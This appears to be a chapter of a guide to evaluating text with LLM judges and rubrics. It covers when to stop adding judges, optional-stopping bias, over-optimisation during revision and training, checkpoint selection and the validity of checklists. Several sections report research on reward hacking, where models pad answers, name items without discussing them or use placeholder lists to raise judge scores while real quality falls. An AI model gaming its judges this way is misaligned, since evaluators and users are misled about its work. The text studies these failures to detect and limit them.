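Each added judge makes a panel more expensive, and later judges may add almost nothing because their errors are correlated with those of earlier ones. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, decide when a panel is big enough using human-labelled examples split into three parts. The method uses the first part to learn how to predict the correct label from each combination of verdicts. It uses the second to test every unused judge and add the one that most reduces the squared error of the panel's predictions, provided the reduction exceeds 0.005. It repeats this step until no judge clears the threshold. The third part is for the final test.

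The method then repeats the search within chosen subsets, so a judge that helps only with, say, deliberately misleading examples gets called only for those. These are the results on four of the tasks, with the cost of one LLM call set at 1:

| Task | Best single judge | Whole panel | Stopped panel | Cost, stopped and whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reasoning in a maths answer valid? | 62.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 2.9 and 6.1 |
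| Which response follows the instruction? (LLMBar) | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 3.5 and 7 |
| Which response do people prefer? (Arena100K) | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 1 and 7 |
| Is the answer to a hard maths problem right? (MATH-500) | 91.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 1.7 and 5 |

The best policy on Arena100K was to stop after one judge, but on MATH-500 the full panel was still more accurate. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers, a trained combination of all seven judges had a squared error of 0.020, against 0.029 for the stopped panel. A full panel can therefore be worth using when accuracy matters more than cost, provided that the evaluator has enough labels to learn how to combine the judges.

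The stopping rule depends on what a judge adds, and a test with duplicates shows why. Zhu and colleagues put four exact copies of one judge into the LLMBar pool. The copies did not affect the stopped panel, whose error stayed at 0.188. A method that weighted judges by their estimated reliability counted the copies as extra support, and its error rose from 0.206 to 0.286.

The threshold is harder to choose because its effect varies by task. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.020 cut the calls for the maths reasoning task from 3.1 to 1.3 and lowered accuracy from 67.9% to 63.7%. On LLMBar, the same change halved the calls and slightly improved accuracy. Because the method adds judges one at a time, it can miss a pair that helps only when used together. The method also requires running every candidate judge on the labelled examples first, so the savings begin only with later batches.

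### Stopping when the result looks good

All these rules are safer than stopping when the score looks favourable. Suppose half of a model's texts meet every constraint. An evaluator grades one text and, if it passes, stops and reports 100%. If it fails, the evaluator grades a second text and reports the average of the two. The evaluator will report 100% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 0% a quarter of the time. These reports average 62.5% instead of 50%, even though every verdict is correct, because the evaluator grades a second text only when the first one fails.

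This problem is well known in clinical trials. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*, the protocol for a study of such trials, explains that a trial may stop at a "random high" and that similar trials would then be expected to find a smaller effect. According to *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial*, trials stopped early for benefit overstate the relative benefit by about 30% on average.

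Checking the results repeatedly also makes false winners more likely. If an evaluator compares two equally good models at the usual 5% significance level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, the chance of declaring a winner is about 14%. An evaluator who fixes the number of checks in advance can correct for this. The Pocock method, which Arviv and colleagues use, sets one stricter threshold for every check. For five checks, the threshold is a *p*-value of about 0.016, which brings the overall chance of a false winner back to 5%.

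Other tests let the evaluator check the evidence after every result. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, use one to decide whether an update has made a model better, worse or neither. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, before each new human label, bets that the model has improved. If the model hasn't improved, the odds never favour the evaluator, so the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence of improvement, whenever it happens. Their full method, SOLD, runs four such tests and requires a stake of 40. It uses an LLM judge to help choose which answers people should label. In their experiments, SOLD needed fewer labels than the alternatives.

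Bayesians reply instead that the stopping rule doesn't matter, because a posterior distribution depends on the prior and the data, and the data are the same whatever made the evaluator stop. Pilditch relies on this principle for optstop's group estimates, but not for its single-item estimates, whose prior changes with the data. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* agrees that the stopping rule doesn't affect a Bayes factor, the Bayesian measure of how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another, but says that conventional error rates depend on it. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* objects that people often overlook the limits of this principle. The coin-tossing judge illustrates one limit, since the Beta rule's 96.9% is accurate on average over judges whose tendencies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but can be badly wrong for the particular judge in use.

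Fixing the stopping rule in advance prevents the evaluator from stopping when the score looks best and makes it possible to calculate the error rate, but the score at the stopping point can still be biased. The evaluator in the two-text example followed a fixed rule and still reported 62.5% on average. Rules based on precision are less prone to this bias because they end the evaluation when the interval is narrow enough, whether the score is high or low. Some bias can remain because intervals for rates are narrowest near 0% and 100%. An evaluator who stops because one model has clearly won should treat the size of its lead as provisional and measure it again on new texts, with the number of texts chosen beforehand.

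## Stopping revision or training early

A model revising a draft tries to meet the constraints the judge said it failed, and a model in training becomes more likely to write whatever the judge scored highly. The text usually improves at first. Later, the score may keep rising while quality, measured another way, stalls or falls. Researchers call this *over-optimisation* and try to limit it by stopping early or going back to an earlier version.

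### How the score and quality come apart

One cause is length, because extra sentences can meet more constraints and lose no points unless the rubric penalises them. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric-based training, a model trained on medical constraints wrote answers four times as long as before. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, it replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both constraints that physicians had written for the case.

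Another cause is that training rewards a "met" verdict whether or not it is correct. Suppose a careful attempt at a constraint earns "met" 50% of the time, while a vaguer passage that doesn't satisfy the constraint earns it 70% of the time. Training will favour the vaguer passage. As such passages become more common, the judge's specificity falls, even though the judge hasn't changed. Error rates measured before training can therefore be badly out of date by the end.

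Rubrics also have gaps. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports how small edits to an untrained model's answers changed the reward in 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Removing the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, and adding a needless high-risk test changed it by 0.3, because no constraint forbade the test. Paraphrasing alone changed the reward by about 1 point, so neither fault had a clearly larger effect than rewording. An evaluator can run this check before training.

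### Four rules for stopping

The *training judge* is the judge whose score the process is trying to raise. A *reference judge* is a stronger or independent judge that checks the results from time to time. Most stopping rules use one or both:

| Rule | Stop when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The score reaches a set level, such as 80% | One lucky set of verdicts is enough |
| Plateau | The score hasn't beaten its previous best for several rounds | An over-optimised score may keep rising |
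| Little change | Consecutive drafts are nearly the same | A text can stop changing while it is still poor |
| Divergence | The training judge's score rises while the reference judge's falls | The reference judge costs more and also makes mistakes |

Stopping at a threshold is particularly risky with a noisy judge. For example, if a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.8 and independent errors, a protocol that actually meets seven of ten constraints has a 27% chance of reaching a threshold of 80%. If five rounds of revision leave the protocol's true quality unchanged, the chance that at least one draft reaches the threshold is about 80%. Judging a passing draft a second time before accepting it would prevent many of these false passes.

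A plateau rule handles noise better because it stops only after several rounds without improvement and returns the best version so far, not the last one. It can't detect over-optimisation from the training judge's score alone, since that score may still be rising.

### Revising essays and crop advice

In an early demonstration, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), a language model revised 23 college application essays five times each, with the same model acting as author and judge. People with a background in the humanities graded the essays from 1 to 10, using the same rubric as the judge. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores fell by the last revision. Both kinds of score kept improving only for grammar and punctuation.

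The history that the author and judge shared seems to have caused much of the gap. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which was given one essay at a time without the earlier discussion, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge were given different numbers of past drafts. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and the human scores for its essays were rising towards the end. Both models are now old, but judging each draft in a fresh conversation is still an easy precaution.

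Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, followed a revision loop for longer. Claude Sonnet 4 turned an analysis of rice yields in 28 Japanese fields into advice for farmers, then revised the advice ten times. In each round it wrote code for further analyses, read the results and rewrote its recommendations. Twelve crop scientists and 14 LLM judges graded all 11 versions in random order, without knowing which round each came from. They rated seven qualities, such as clarity and practicality, from 1 to 7 instead of giving yes/no verdicts. The average ratings were:

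| Graders | Round 0 | Highest | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (round 3) | 2.64 |
| LLM judges | 4.78 | 6.21 (round 4) | 5.18 |

The judges' and experts' ratings both rose and then fell, but the judges rated the loop's final version better than its first, while the experts rated it clearly worse.

The early gains came from detail. For example, round 0 recommended shallow flooding in hot periods, while round 3 gave water depths in centimetres and temperatures at which to act. Later rounds became longer and more abstract, and added economic reasoning even though the data contained no prices or costs. Both the experts and the LLM judges still gave higher ratings for cost consideration, so human graders can also reward content that has no basis in the data.

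Yamaguchi and colleagues then checked whether each judge could find the round where the experts' ratings peaked. They used eight series of ratings, one for each quality and one for the average. The best judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro, came within one round of the peak on seven of the eight series. The worst, Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, came within one round on only one. The average of all 14 judges was within one round on every series.

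These results are less conclusive than the percentages suggest, because all eight series cover the same 11 texts. Always choosing round 3 would also have come within one round of the experts' peak on seven of the series, counting either round where the peak was tied. Nobody would have known in advance to choose round 3, but one revision loop can't show how well a judge would do on another.

The judges rated every quality 1.4 to 2.3 points higher than the experts did. This matters little for stopping, because adding the same amount to every round doesn't move the peak. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest having experts score one pilot run, keeping the judges whose scores peak where the experts' do, and excluding models from the same family as the writer. Later runs can stop once the judges' best score no longer improves, and an expert then checks the selected version. Yamaguchi and colleagues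 present this as guidance from a single case, not a validated procedure.

### Stopping when drafts stop changing

A loop can also stop without consulting a judge. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, had one copy of a small model answer questions from supplied documents while another copy criticised the answers. An embedding model, which represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, converted each draft into such a list, or vector. The change between consecutive drafts was

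distance = 1 − cosine similarity of the two vectors

A distance of 0 means the vectors point in the same direction. The loop stopped when the distance was below 0.06 twice in a row, or after six drafts.

Shrivastava generated six drafts for each of 60 test questions and then applied every rule to the same drafts. The comparison is with always writing six, and the quality score runs from 0 to 1:

| Rule | Average drafts | Tokens used | Change in quality score |
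|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when drafts stop changing | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Always stop after three drafts | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Keep the first draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Also consult a judge every round | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Pick the best-scoring draft in hindsight | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

The distance rule saved more than a third of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, though the sample was too small to rule out a loss of more than 0.02. A fixed limit of three drafts saved even more. Consulting a judge every round used far more tokens than it saved. The questions had short answers, so revision could improve them little. On one yes/no question, the answer grew from 16 words to 162 by the fourth draft. A long trial protocol might benefit more from revision, and the distance rule might then be more useful.

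Picking the best draft in hindsight raises the score by 0.115, but some or all of that gain could be random error, because the same small judge both chose the draft and scored it. If six drafts are equally good and the judge's errors are independent, the highest score will average about 1.27 standard deviations above the true value. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.09 would be enough to produce the whole gain. Some drafts probably were better than others, but this experiment can't show by how much.

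### Training a model to write research plans

In training, over-optimisation changes the model itself. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. They couldn't run thousands of proposed studies to see which worked, so they extracted constraints from papers whose authors had already solved the problem.

Llama 4 Maverick extracted up to three insights from each paper. For each insight, it wrote a research goal describing the problem the authors had faced, 15 possible constraints and a reference plan. Claude Sonnet 4 cut each list to ten constraints and kept the best goal from each paper. This produced 6,872 training goals in machine learning. Goel and colleagues built similar sets from medical papers and from preprints in eight subjects.

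One goal was to design a system that improves the documentation language models read when they use software tools. Some of the goal's constraints repeat its explicit demands, such as full automation. Others cover things a good plan needs but the goal doesn't mention, including a way to decide when to stop editing by comparing consecutive versions.

The judge doesn't simply answer whether the plan meets a constraint. It finds the relevant part of the plan and lists which of seven general guidelines that part violates:

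1. It handles everything the constraint asks for.
2. It is detailed and specific.
3. It has no overlooked flaws.
4. It gives good reasons.
5. It is efficient in cost and effort.
6. It raises no ethical problems.
7. It is consistent with the rest of the plan.

The constraint counts as met only if the list of violations is empty. A plan that mentions a suitable experiment but describes it vaguely therefore fails. The reward is

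reward = satisfaction rate − penalty

The penalty is 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or lacks the required formatting, and 0 otherwise. A plan that meets six of ten constraints earns 0.6, or −0.4 if it is 800 words long. Goel and colleagues added the limit because plans grew much longer in early experiments. The model could still reason at any length before writing the plan.

The main model was Qwen3-30B, and the training judge was a frozen copy of it from before training. The judge could see the constraints and a reference plan, both hidden from the model writing the plan, so checking a plan was easier than writing one. Models of this size tended to grade leniently, so the judge was prompted to list the plan's weaknesses before grading each constraint.

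Training used a method called GRPO. The model writes several plans for the same goal, here eight, and each plan's reward is compared with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Each training step then makes plans with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

In tests on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the guidelines and the goal-specific constraints both improved the results of training. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the untrained model met 12.0% of constraints and the model trained with the full method met 29.7%. Training without the guidelines gave 19.8%, and training with the guidelines but without goal-specific constraints gave 20.9%. Training the model to imitate the reference plans lowered its score to 3.4%, although the plans themselves met 24.1% of constraints. The model copied the plans' style but began to miss even requirements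 that were explicit in the goal.

### Choosing step 100

During the main training run, Goel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as a reference judge on a separate set of goals. Scores from the training judge and the reference judge both rose at first. Near step 120, the reference judge's scores began to lag behind the training judge's, which kept rising. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the training judge's scores. Goel and colleagues chose the model saved at step 100 for their main results.

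Scores on the seven guidelines help explain the divergence. Early in training, both judges scored the plans as increasingly specific, but after about step 140 only the training judge's specificity scores kept rising. On cost and effort, the training judge's scores rose while the reference judge's fell. Stopping at step 100 limited the superfluous detail but couldn't remove a fault that the training judge had been rewarding.

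Human experts later found that fault too. Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the untrained model and the step-100 model for 100 test goals. Three experts assessed each pair, with 45 minutes allotted for each assessment. They preferred the trained model on most questions:

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
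| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is more sound? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, without needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The 70% is a share of individual assessments, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of goals. When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model 31 times and the untrained one twice. The average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, where 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes. The experts rated 84% of the constraints as at least necessary for a good plan.

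A majority vote of three stronger LLM judges agreed with the experts' consensus at a kappa of 0.297. This is above chance but too low to trust the vote on a single pair of plans, though an average over many pairs can still be informative. The low kappa also weakens the case for the exact stopping point. The experts never compared step 100 with a later version, so the evidence of decline after step 120 comes from Claude Sonnet 4 and from reading examples. The study supports training to step 100 over not training at all, but it can't show that step 100 was better than step 150.

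### Monitoring training with two judges

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared judges regularly during training. Every 20 steps, the model answered prompts from a different benchmark, and two judges graded the same responses. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, was the reference judge. Using Sonnet only for these checks kept the cost manageable.

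On medical prompts, the reference judge's score for Qwen3-8B peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the reference judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

Two judges' scores moving in opposite directions is better evidence of over-optimisation than a large gap between them, which may only mean that one judge is stricter. If a judge does better than chance and its sensitivity and specificity stay constant, its score rises and falls with the true satisfaction rate. Two such judges may give very different scores, but those scores must move in the same direction. If one rises while the other falls, at least one judge's error rates must have changed.

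The curves alone can't show which judge changed, so Yang and colleagues examined individual constraints at step 600. The training judge accepted 87.7% of the medical constraints and the reference judge 48.7%. For 41.5% of the constraints, the training judge accepted what the reference judge rejected, and the reverse happened for only 2.5%. If the reference judge was right, the training judge accepted about 95% of the constraints that were met but rejected only 19% of those that weren't. Late responses also relied heavily on repeated headings and placeholder lists, so the training judge was probably the one at fault.

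The method called Rubric Dropout tries to slow this decline. At each step, the software removes a random share of the constraints from the reward, and all responses to the same prompt face the same remaining constraints. A shortcut that satisfies one constraint then earns nothing whenever that constraint is absent. These are the reference judge's scores:

| Constraints dropped | Medical: best | Medical: steps 400–600 | Science: best | Science: steps 400–600 |
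|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout made long training less harmful but barely changed the best score. On both benchmarks, stopping the ordinary run near its peak would have been better than training to the end with dropout. Someone who can regularly check outputs with a reference judge should probably rely on those checks first and use dropout as protection against stopping too late.

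Duplicate constraints weaken the protection. If two constraints require the same thing and the software drops each with 50% probability, it removes both only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped constraints with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. This raised the late reference scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Almost every result comes from a single training run, so small differences may not repeat.

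### Why the decline follows an improvement

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, trace the rise and fall to mistakes in ranking the best answers. Their theory considers training that raises the score while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. The result is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × *e*^(score/β)

A smaller β allows stronger optimisation. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the ratio of the probability of an answer that scores 1 to that of an answer that scores 0.5 by about 148. The result of strong optimisation therefore depends mostly on how the judge ranks the highest-scoring answers.

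Suppose the true quality of a model's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the judge ranks them correctly except that it reverses the order of the best 40%. Mild optimisation moves the model away from poor answers, and average quality rises from 0.50 to about 0.70. Stronger optimisation then concentrates on the answers with the highest scores, whose true quality is 0.60, so the average falls towards 0.60. The judge's score rises throughout. If the judge reverses the worst 40% instead, average quality approaches 1 under strong optimisation.

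Many rubrics distinguish poorly between good answers, which meet most of the constraints and tie. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare the two highest-scoring answers to a prompt and add or refine constraints to separate them, then repeat this with a varied set of strong answers. On health prompts, training a model with the refined rubrics instead of the originals raised its win rate against a stronger model from 21.7% to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 also judged those comparisons, but the score on the physician-written HealthBench rubrics rose too, from 0.300 to 0.351.

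Refining the rubrics delayed over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. With the refined rubrics, the better of two strong answers got the higher score only 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3%, counting ties as errors. A better rubric can allow more training before quality declines, but someone still has to monitor for that decline.

### When no stopping point is good

Stopping early helps only if quality rises before it falls. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medical training began to do harm almost immediately. The study tracked Qwen3-4B's *coverage*, its score on HealthBench's case-specific constraints, and *appropriateness*, its score on separate constraints written by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

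In a repeat of the training with regular checks, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by the end. Every checkpoint scored lower on this measure than the untrained model, so stopping early could limit the decline but couldn't yield a version that improved on both scores.

Length wasn't the main cause in this case. A variant that wrote answers 42% shorter had an appropriateness of 27.1, almost as low as before. A penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning.

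Changing how the verdicts were combined helped more. With the usual weighted average, an answer can make up for a missed decision by meeting easy constraints. The study's alternative, ProRubric, divides the constraints into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every constraint in it. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care.

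Suppose three constraints, each worth one point, form a group that scores only if all three are met. If the model meets each of the first two half the time, independently, then always meeting the third instead of never meeting it adds 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 points on average. If the model meets each of the first two 90% of the time, the same change adds 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.43 points. The reward therefore favours completing a group over collecting easy points from several.

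Grouping the original constraints without rewording them raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, about a third of the way back to the untrained model's score. ProRubric, which also rewrites the groups and adds failure clauses, reached 36.8 on appropriateness and 35.0 on coverage. Both scores were better than the weighted average's, but appropriateness was still well below the untrained model's. Training the model to imitate good answers supplied with the same dataset raised appropriateness to 66.3, so reinforcement learning wasn't the best way to use these data to improve appropriateness.

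### Why the best checkpoint looks better than it is

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved during training. Choosing the one with the highest score is a sensible way to stop early, but that score will usually be too high. Every measured score contains some random error, and the highest one is likely to be partly due to luck.

Rao and Callison-Burch encountered this problem when they used Autorubric's score to train Qwen3-4B on 321 prompts. Every five steps, they tested the model on 81 other prompts. Gemini-3-Flash was the judge in both training and testing. The test score rose from 0.756 at the start to 0.795 at step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45. A plateau rule would have caught this decline, because the training judge's own score fell. But they hadn't set a stopping rule in advance. They trained to the end, then picked step 25 because it had the highest score of the ten checkpoints,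 counting the starting model.

The gain of 0.039 had a *p*-value of 0.032, which isn't corrected for choosing among checkpoints. If nine trained checkpoints were equally good and had independent errors, the best would score about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. The reported results suggest a standard error of roughly 0.012 for one checkpoint, so selection alone could add nearly 0.02, almost half the measured gain. The true inflation is probably smaller because the checkpoints weren't equally good.

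A second test found a smaller gain. Rao and Callison-Burch generated new responses from the starting model and the step-25 model, and GPT-5.4-mini graded them. The score rose from 0.772 to 0.795 (*p* = 0.243). The number of responses meeting every constraint rose from 25 to 26, compared with the earlier rise from 21 to 30 under Gemini-3-Flash. The new judge, the new responses and the loss of the selection advantage could each explain part of the difference.

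More frequent checks make the peak easier to find, but they also make it more likely that some checkpoint will score high by chance. Neighbouring checkpoints can help show whether an improvement is real. All the checkpoints from step 15 to step 35 beat the starting model, which is better evidence of improvement than the single score at step 25. A fair estimate of the gain still requires prompts that were not used to choose the checkpoint. Goel and colleagues met this requirement by choosing step 100 on validation goals and having the experts compare plans for separate test goals.

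## Whether a higher score means a better text

A report that a protocol meets seven of ten SPIRIT constraints is true if the verdicts are right. Evaluators often also want to claim that this protocol is better than one that meets six. *Validity* is the extent to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what people say it measures. Claiming that one protocol is better requires much more evidence than reporting how many constraints each one meets.

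The argument from the satisfaction rate to quality has four premises:

1. Coverage: the constraints include what matters in a text of this kind.
2. Relevance: each constraint is worth meeting in this particular text.
3. Accuracy: the judge's verdicts are right.
4. Combination: the average weighs successes against failures as an informed reader would.

When people revise texts or train models to raise the score, a higher score means a better text only if score and quality remain linked under that optimisation.

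The score can be useful even if some of these assumptions hold only roughly. But a bad text can score well if the constraints leave out something important, and irrelevant constraints can make a good text score badly.

### Whether a list can cover what matters

*Content validity* is the extent to which the items in a test represent everything the test is meant to measure. A rubric that follows SPIRIT closely has good content validity as a measure of complete reporting. It has much less content validity as a measure of whether a trial is worth running, because SPIRIT covers what a protocol reports and not how good the methods are.

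A broader objection comes from education. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) argues that criteria fixed in advance can't fully capture the quality of work with no single right answer, such as an essay, a design or a consultation with a client. Any list is only a sample of the criteria that could matter. Published rubrics for written work commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler collected more than 50 from such lists, and the collection was still incomplete. Some qualities that experts recognise may also be impossible to put into words, so nobody can add them to a list.

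Quality also depends on how the parts of a text work together, so a longer list of criteria doesn't solve the problem. Six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations. Any of these could matter in a given text, but a rubric that scores each criterion separately measures none of them.

Sadler reports that teachers who grade with such lists sometimes find a piece of work brilliant overall even though it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre overall even though it does well on each one. Many then adjust the separate marks until the total matches their overall judgement. In other cases a teacher can name the missing criterion but can't use it, because the students were promised a grade based on the published list. Evaluators of language models have a similar problem, since changing the rubric after reading one model's answers makes the comparison with other models unfair.

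Sadler concludes that a list of criteria is sufficient only if nobody can find or write an outstanding piece of work that falls short on some criterion, or a piece that is strong on every criterion but not good.

The evidence for these problems comes from conversations with academics, not from measured grades. A mismatch between two grades also doesn't show which one is wrong. Sadler accepts that overall judgements can't be checked independently and have well-documented faults. Graders drift towards leniency or severity, let one student's work affect the next student's grade, and respond to what they know about the student. The specialists who graded InFoBench responses agreed with one another more when they answered separate questions than when they gave overall grades.

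Rubrics for language models partly avoid the objection because their constraints are often more specific than the criteria Sadler has in mind, such as coherence and originality. Graders are less likely to disagree about whether a protocol says its envelopes are opaque than about whether a text is original. Sadler also excludes tasks where a few measurable criteria cover everything people mean by quality, such as designing a solution method that is judged only on whether it works, how efficient it is and how well it handles difficult cases. Writing a trial protocol falls somewhere between such a task and writing an essay. Almost everyone would call missing allocation concealment a defect, but graders can't use a list of reporting items to settle whether the trial asks a good question.

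### When a partial list is good enough

A rubric can miss a lot and still rank texts well if the qualities it omits usually accompany the ones it lists. Suppose quality is the sum of a listed part and an unlisted part, which vary equally from text to text and have a correlation of *r* with each other. Then the correlation between the listed part and overall quality is

√((1 + *r*) / 2)

Suppose a score measures one half of quality without error, both halves vary equally, and *r* is the correlation between them. If *r* is 0.5, the score's correlation with overall quality is 0.87, so it would still track quality closely. If *r* is 0, the correlation falls to 0.71. If *r* is −0.5, perhaps because writers have limited space and use it for what the rubric lists, the correlation is only 0.5.

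Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *UNSPECIFIC*, provide some evidence about this correlation. Their benchmark gives models a writing task with 39 constraints, mostly about content, and LLM judges also score each article's coherence. These are some of the results for stories with general constraints:

| Model | Constraints met | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 95.1% | 3.32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.9% | 3.70 |
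| LFM2 24B | 79.0% | 1.90 |
| Llama-3 8B | 50.5% | 2.36 |

LFM2 24B met far more constraints than Llama-3 8B but wrote less coherent stories. Across all nine models in the benchmark, the correlation between constraint satisfaction and coherence is about 0.64. The satisfaction rate therefore helps predict coherence, but it would mislead anyone choosing between those two models for coherence. The same LLM judges scored both measures, so a shared bias may have raised the correlation.

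### Checklists and experienced doctors

Medical educators have studied a similar problem for decades. In an objective structured clinical examination, candidates move between stations where they interview actors playing patients or carry out simulated procedures. Examiners mark the candidates with a checklist, an overall rating or both.

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared medical students, residents (doctors in specialist training) and experienced family doctors, with 14 in each group. Each person interviewed two simulated patients for 15 minutes. The experienced doctors received the highest overall ratings but the lowest checklist scores.

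*Construct validity* is the extent to which a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. Clinical skill should grow with experience, so a score that falls with experience is probably measuring something else. A checklist that gives a point for each question rewards thoroughness, but experienced doctors may need fewer questions because they can tell early which ones matter. A follow-up, *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues, 2002), used videotaped interviews to study how experts' interviewing style differs from that of novices, because examiners had not traditionally designed measures around levels of expertise.

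Checklists did poorly in other examinations too. When 53 surgery residents performed eight simulated procedures in 1996, surgeons' overall ratings distinguished levels of training better than their checklist scores did. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* reports a correlation of only 0.19 between the checklist scores and overall performance ratings of 144 trainees. The overall ratings correlated with a knowledge test at 0.27, but the checklist scores did so at only 0.14, too low to rule out chance. That checklist was also unreliable, which would weaken its correlation with any other measure.

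Later results are more favorable to checklists. Across 16 studies of simulated clinical tasks, checklist scores and overall ratings correlated at 0.76 on average, and examiners agreed about equally well on both, but overall ratings were more consistent across stations. Examinations of internal medicine residents also did not repeat the early pattern. Overall ratings alone rose with training at only one of 27 stations, while both measures rose equally at 13.

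The checklist's content probably explains part of the difference. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, contrast long lists that reward thoroughness with lists of items that help a doctor decide between competing diagnoses. They cite earlier research on physical examinations in which the diagnostic lists gave more generalisable scores. The format may matter too. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* describes a checklist that did distinguish levels of expertise among 45 physicians performing heart scans, possibly because its items had five levels instead of the usual yes or no.

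Checklist scores sometimes reflect expertise, but a checklist that rewards thoroughness can rank experts below beginners. The risk is similar for language models, which can earn points by mentioning everything. An overall grade from an LLM judge wouldn't necessarily be better, because the examiners who gave the overall ratings were often experts themselves. An LLM judge may not recognise an expert's shortcut when the rubric doesn't describe it.

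### Whether each constraint is worth meeting

Suppose protocol C, for a trial of a new blood-pressure drug, meets all ten constraints in the SPIRIT example. The team calculated its sample size by assuming that the drug will lower blood pressure by 30 mmHg more than the standard treatment, with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg. At the usual 5% significance level, about 12 patients would give the trial at least an 80% chance of detecting that effect. If the real benefit is 5 mmHg, the trial needs about 280 patients for the same chance. Protocol C meets the sample-size constraint because it explains how the team arrived at its number, so it still scores 100%, but a trial with 12 patients would probably miss the drug's real benefit.

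Protocol D is for a trial in a rare disease with a few dozen known patients. It is excellent in every other respect, but it states that nobody outside the team will receive the data, because anyone who did could identify the patients. The data-sharing constraint requires the protocol to state where and how others can obtain the data, so D fails it and scores 90%, which ranks it below the useless protocol.

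An evaluator can fix the sample-size constraint by requiring a plausible assumption about the drug's effect, and the data-sharing constraint by accepting a good reason for withholding the data. But someone has to notice each problem first, and the next protocol may have a different one. For example, C could have a corrected sample size and still test a drug that earlier trials had shown to be ineffective. Evaluators should therefore have a specialist read some of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring texts without seeing the verdicts. If the specialist finds an important fault that the rubric missed, the evaluator can add a constraint for it to the next version of the rubric and rescore every text.

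*Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* notes that doctors who write checklists often disagree about which items to include and how much weight to give them, particularly for physical examinations, where tradition and place of training influence opinion. The consensus behind a standard such as SPIRIT is a good reason to include an item, but it doesn't show that each item makes a trial better. The evidence is stronger for some items, such as allocation concealment, than for others.

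### Constraints that ordinary texts already meet

A constraint can be worth meeting but reveal little about a model's skill. Sharma and colleagues extracted specific constraints from a single article and more general ones from what two similar articles had in common. One specific constraint named the student association that had organised a protest, while its general counterpart required the involvement of student government or community groups.

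GPT-4.1 Mini then wrote an article for each task without seeing any constraints. These are the shares it met anyway:

| Type of article | General constraints | Specific constraints |
|---|---|---|
| News | 53.4% | 23.4% |
| Stories | 60.5% | 30.1% |
| Blogs | 54.1% | 18.9% |

A satisfaction rate of 60% on the general constraints would therefore be little better than a competent writer achieves by accident. In a separate test on news articles, Llama-3 8B was given the general constraints and met 57.9% of them. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the samples and judges may have differed.

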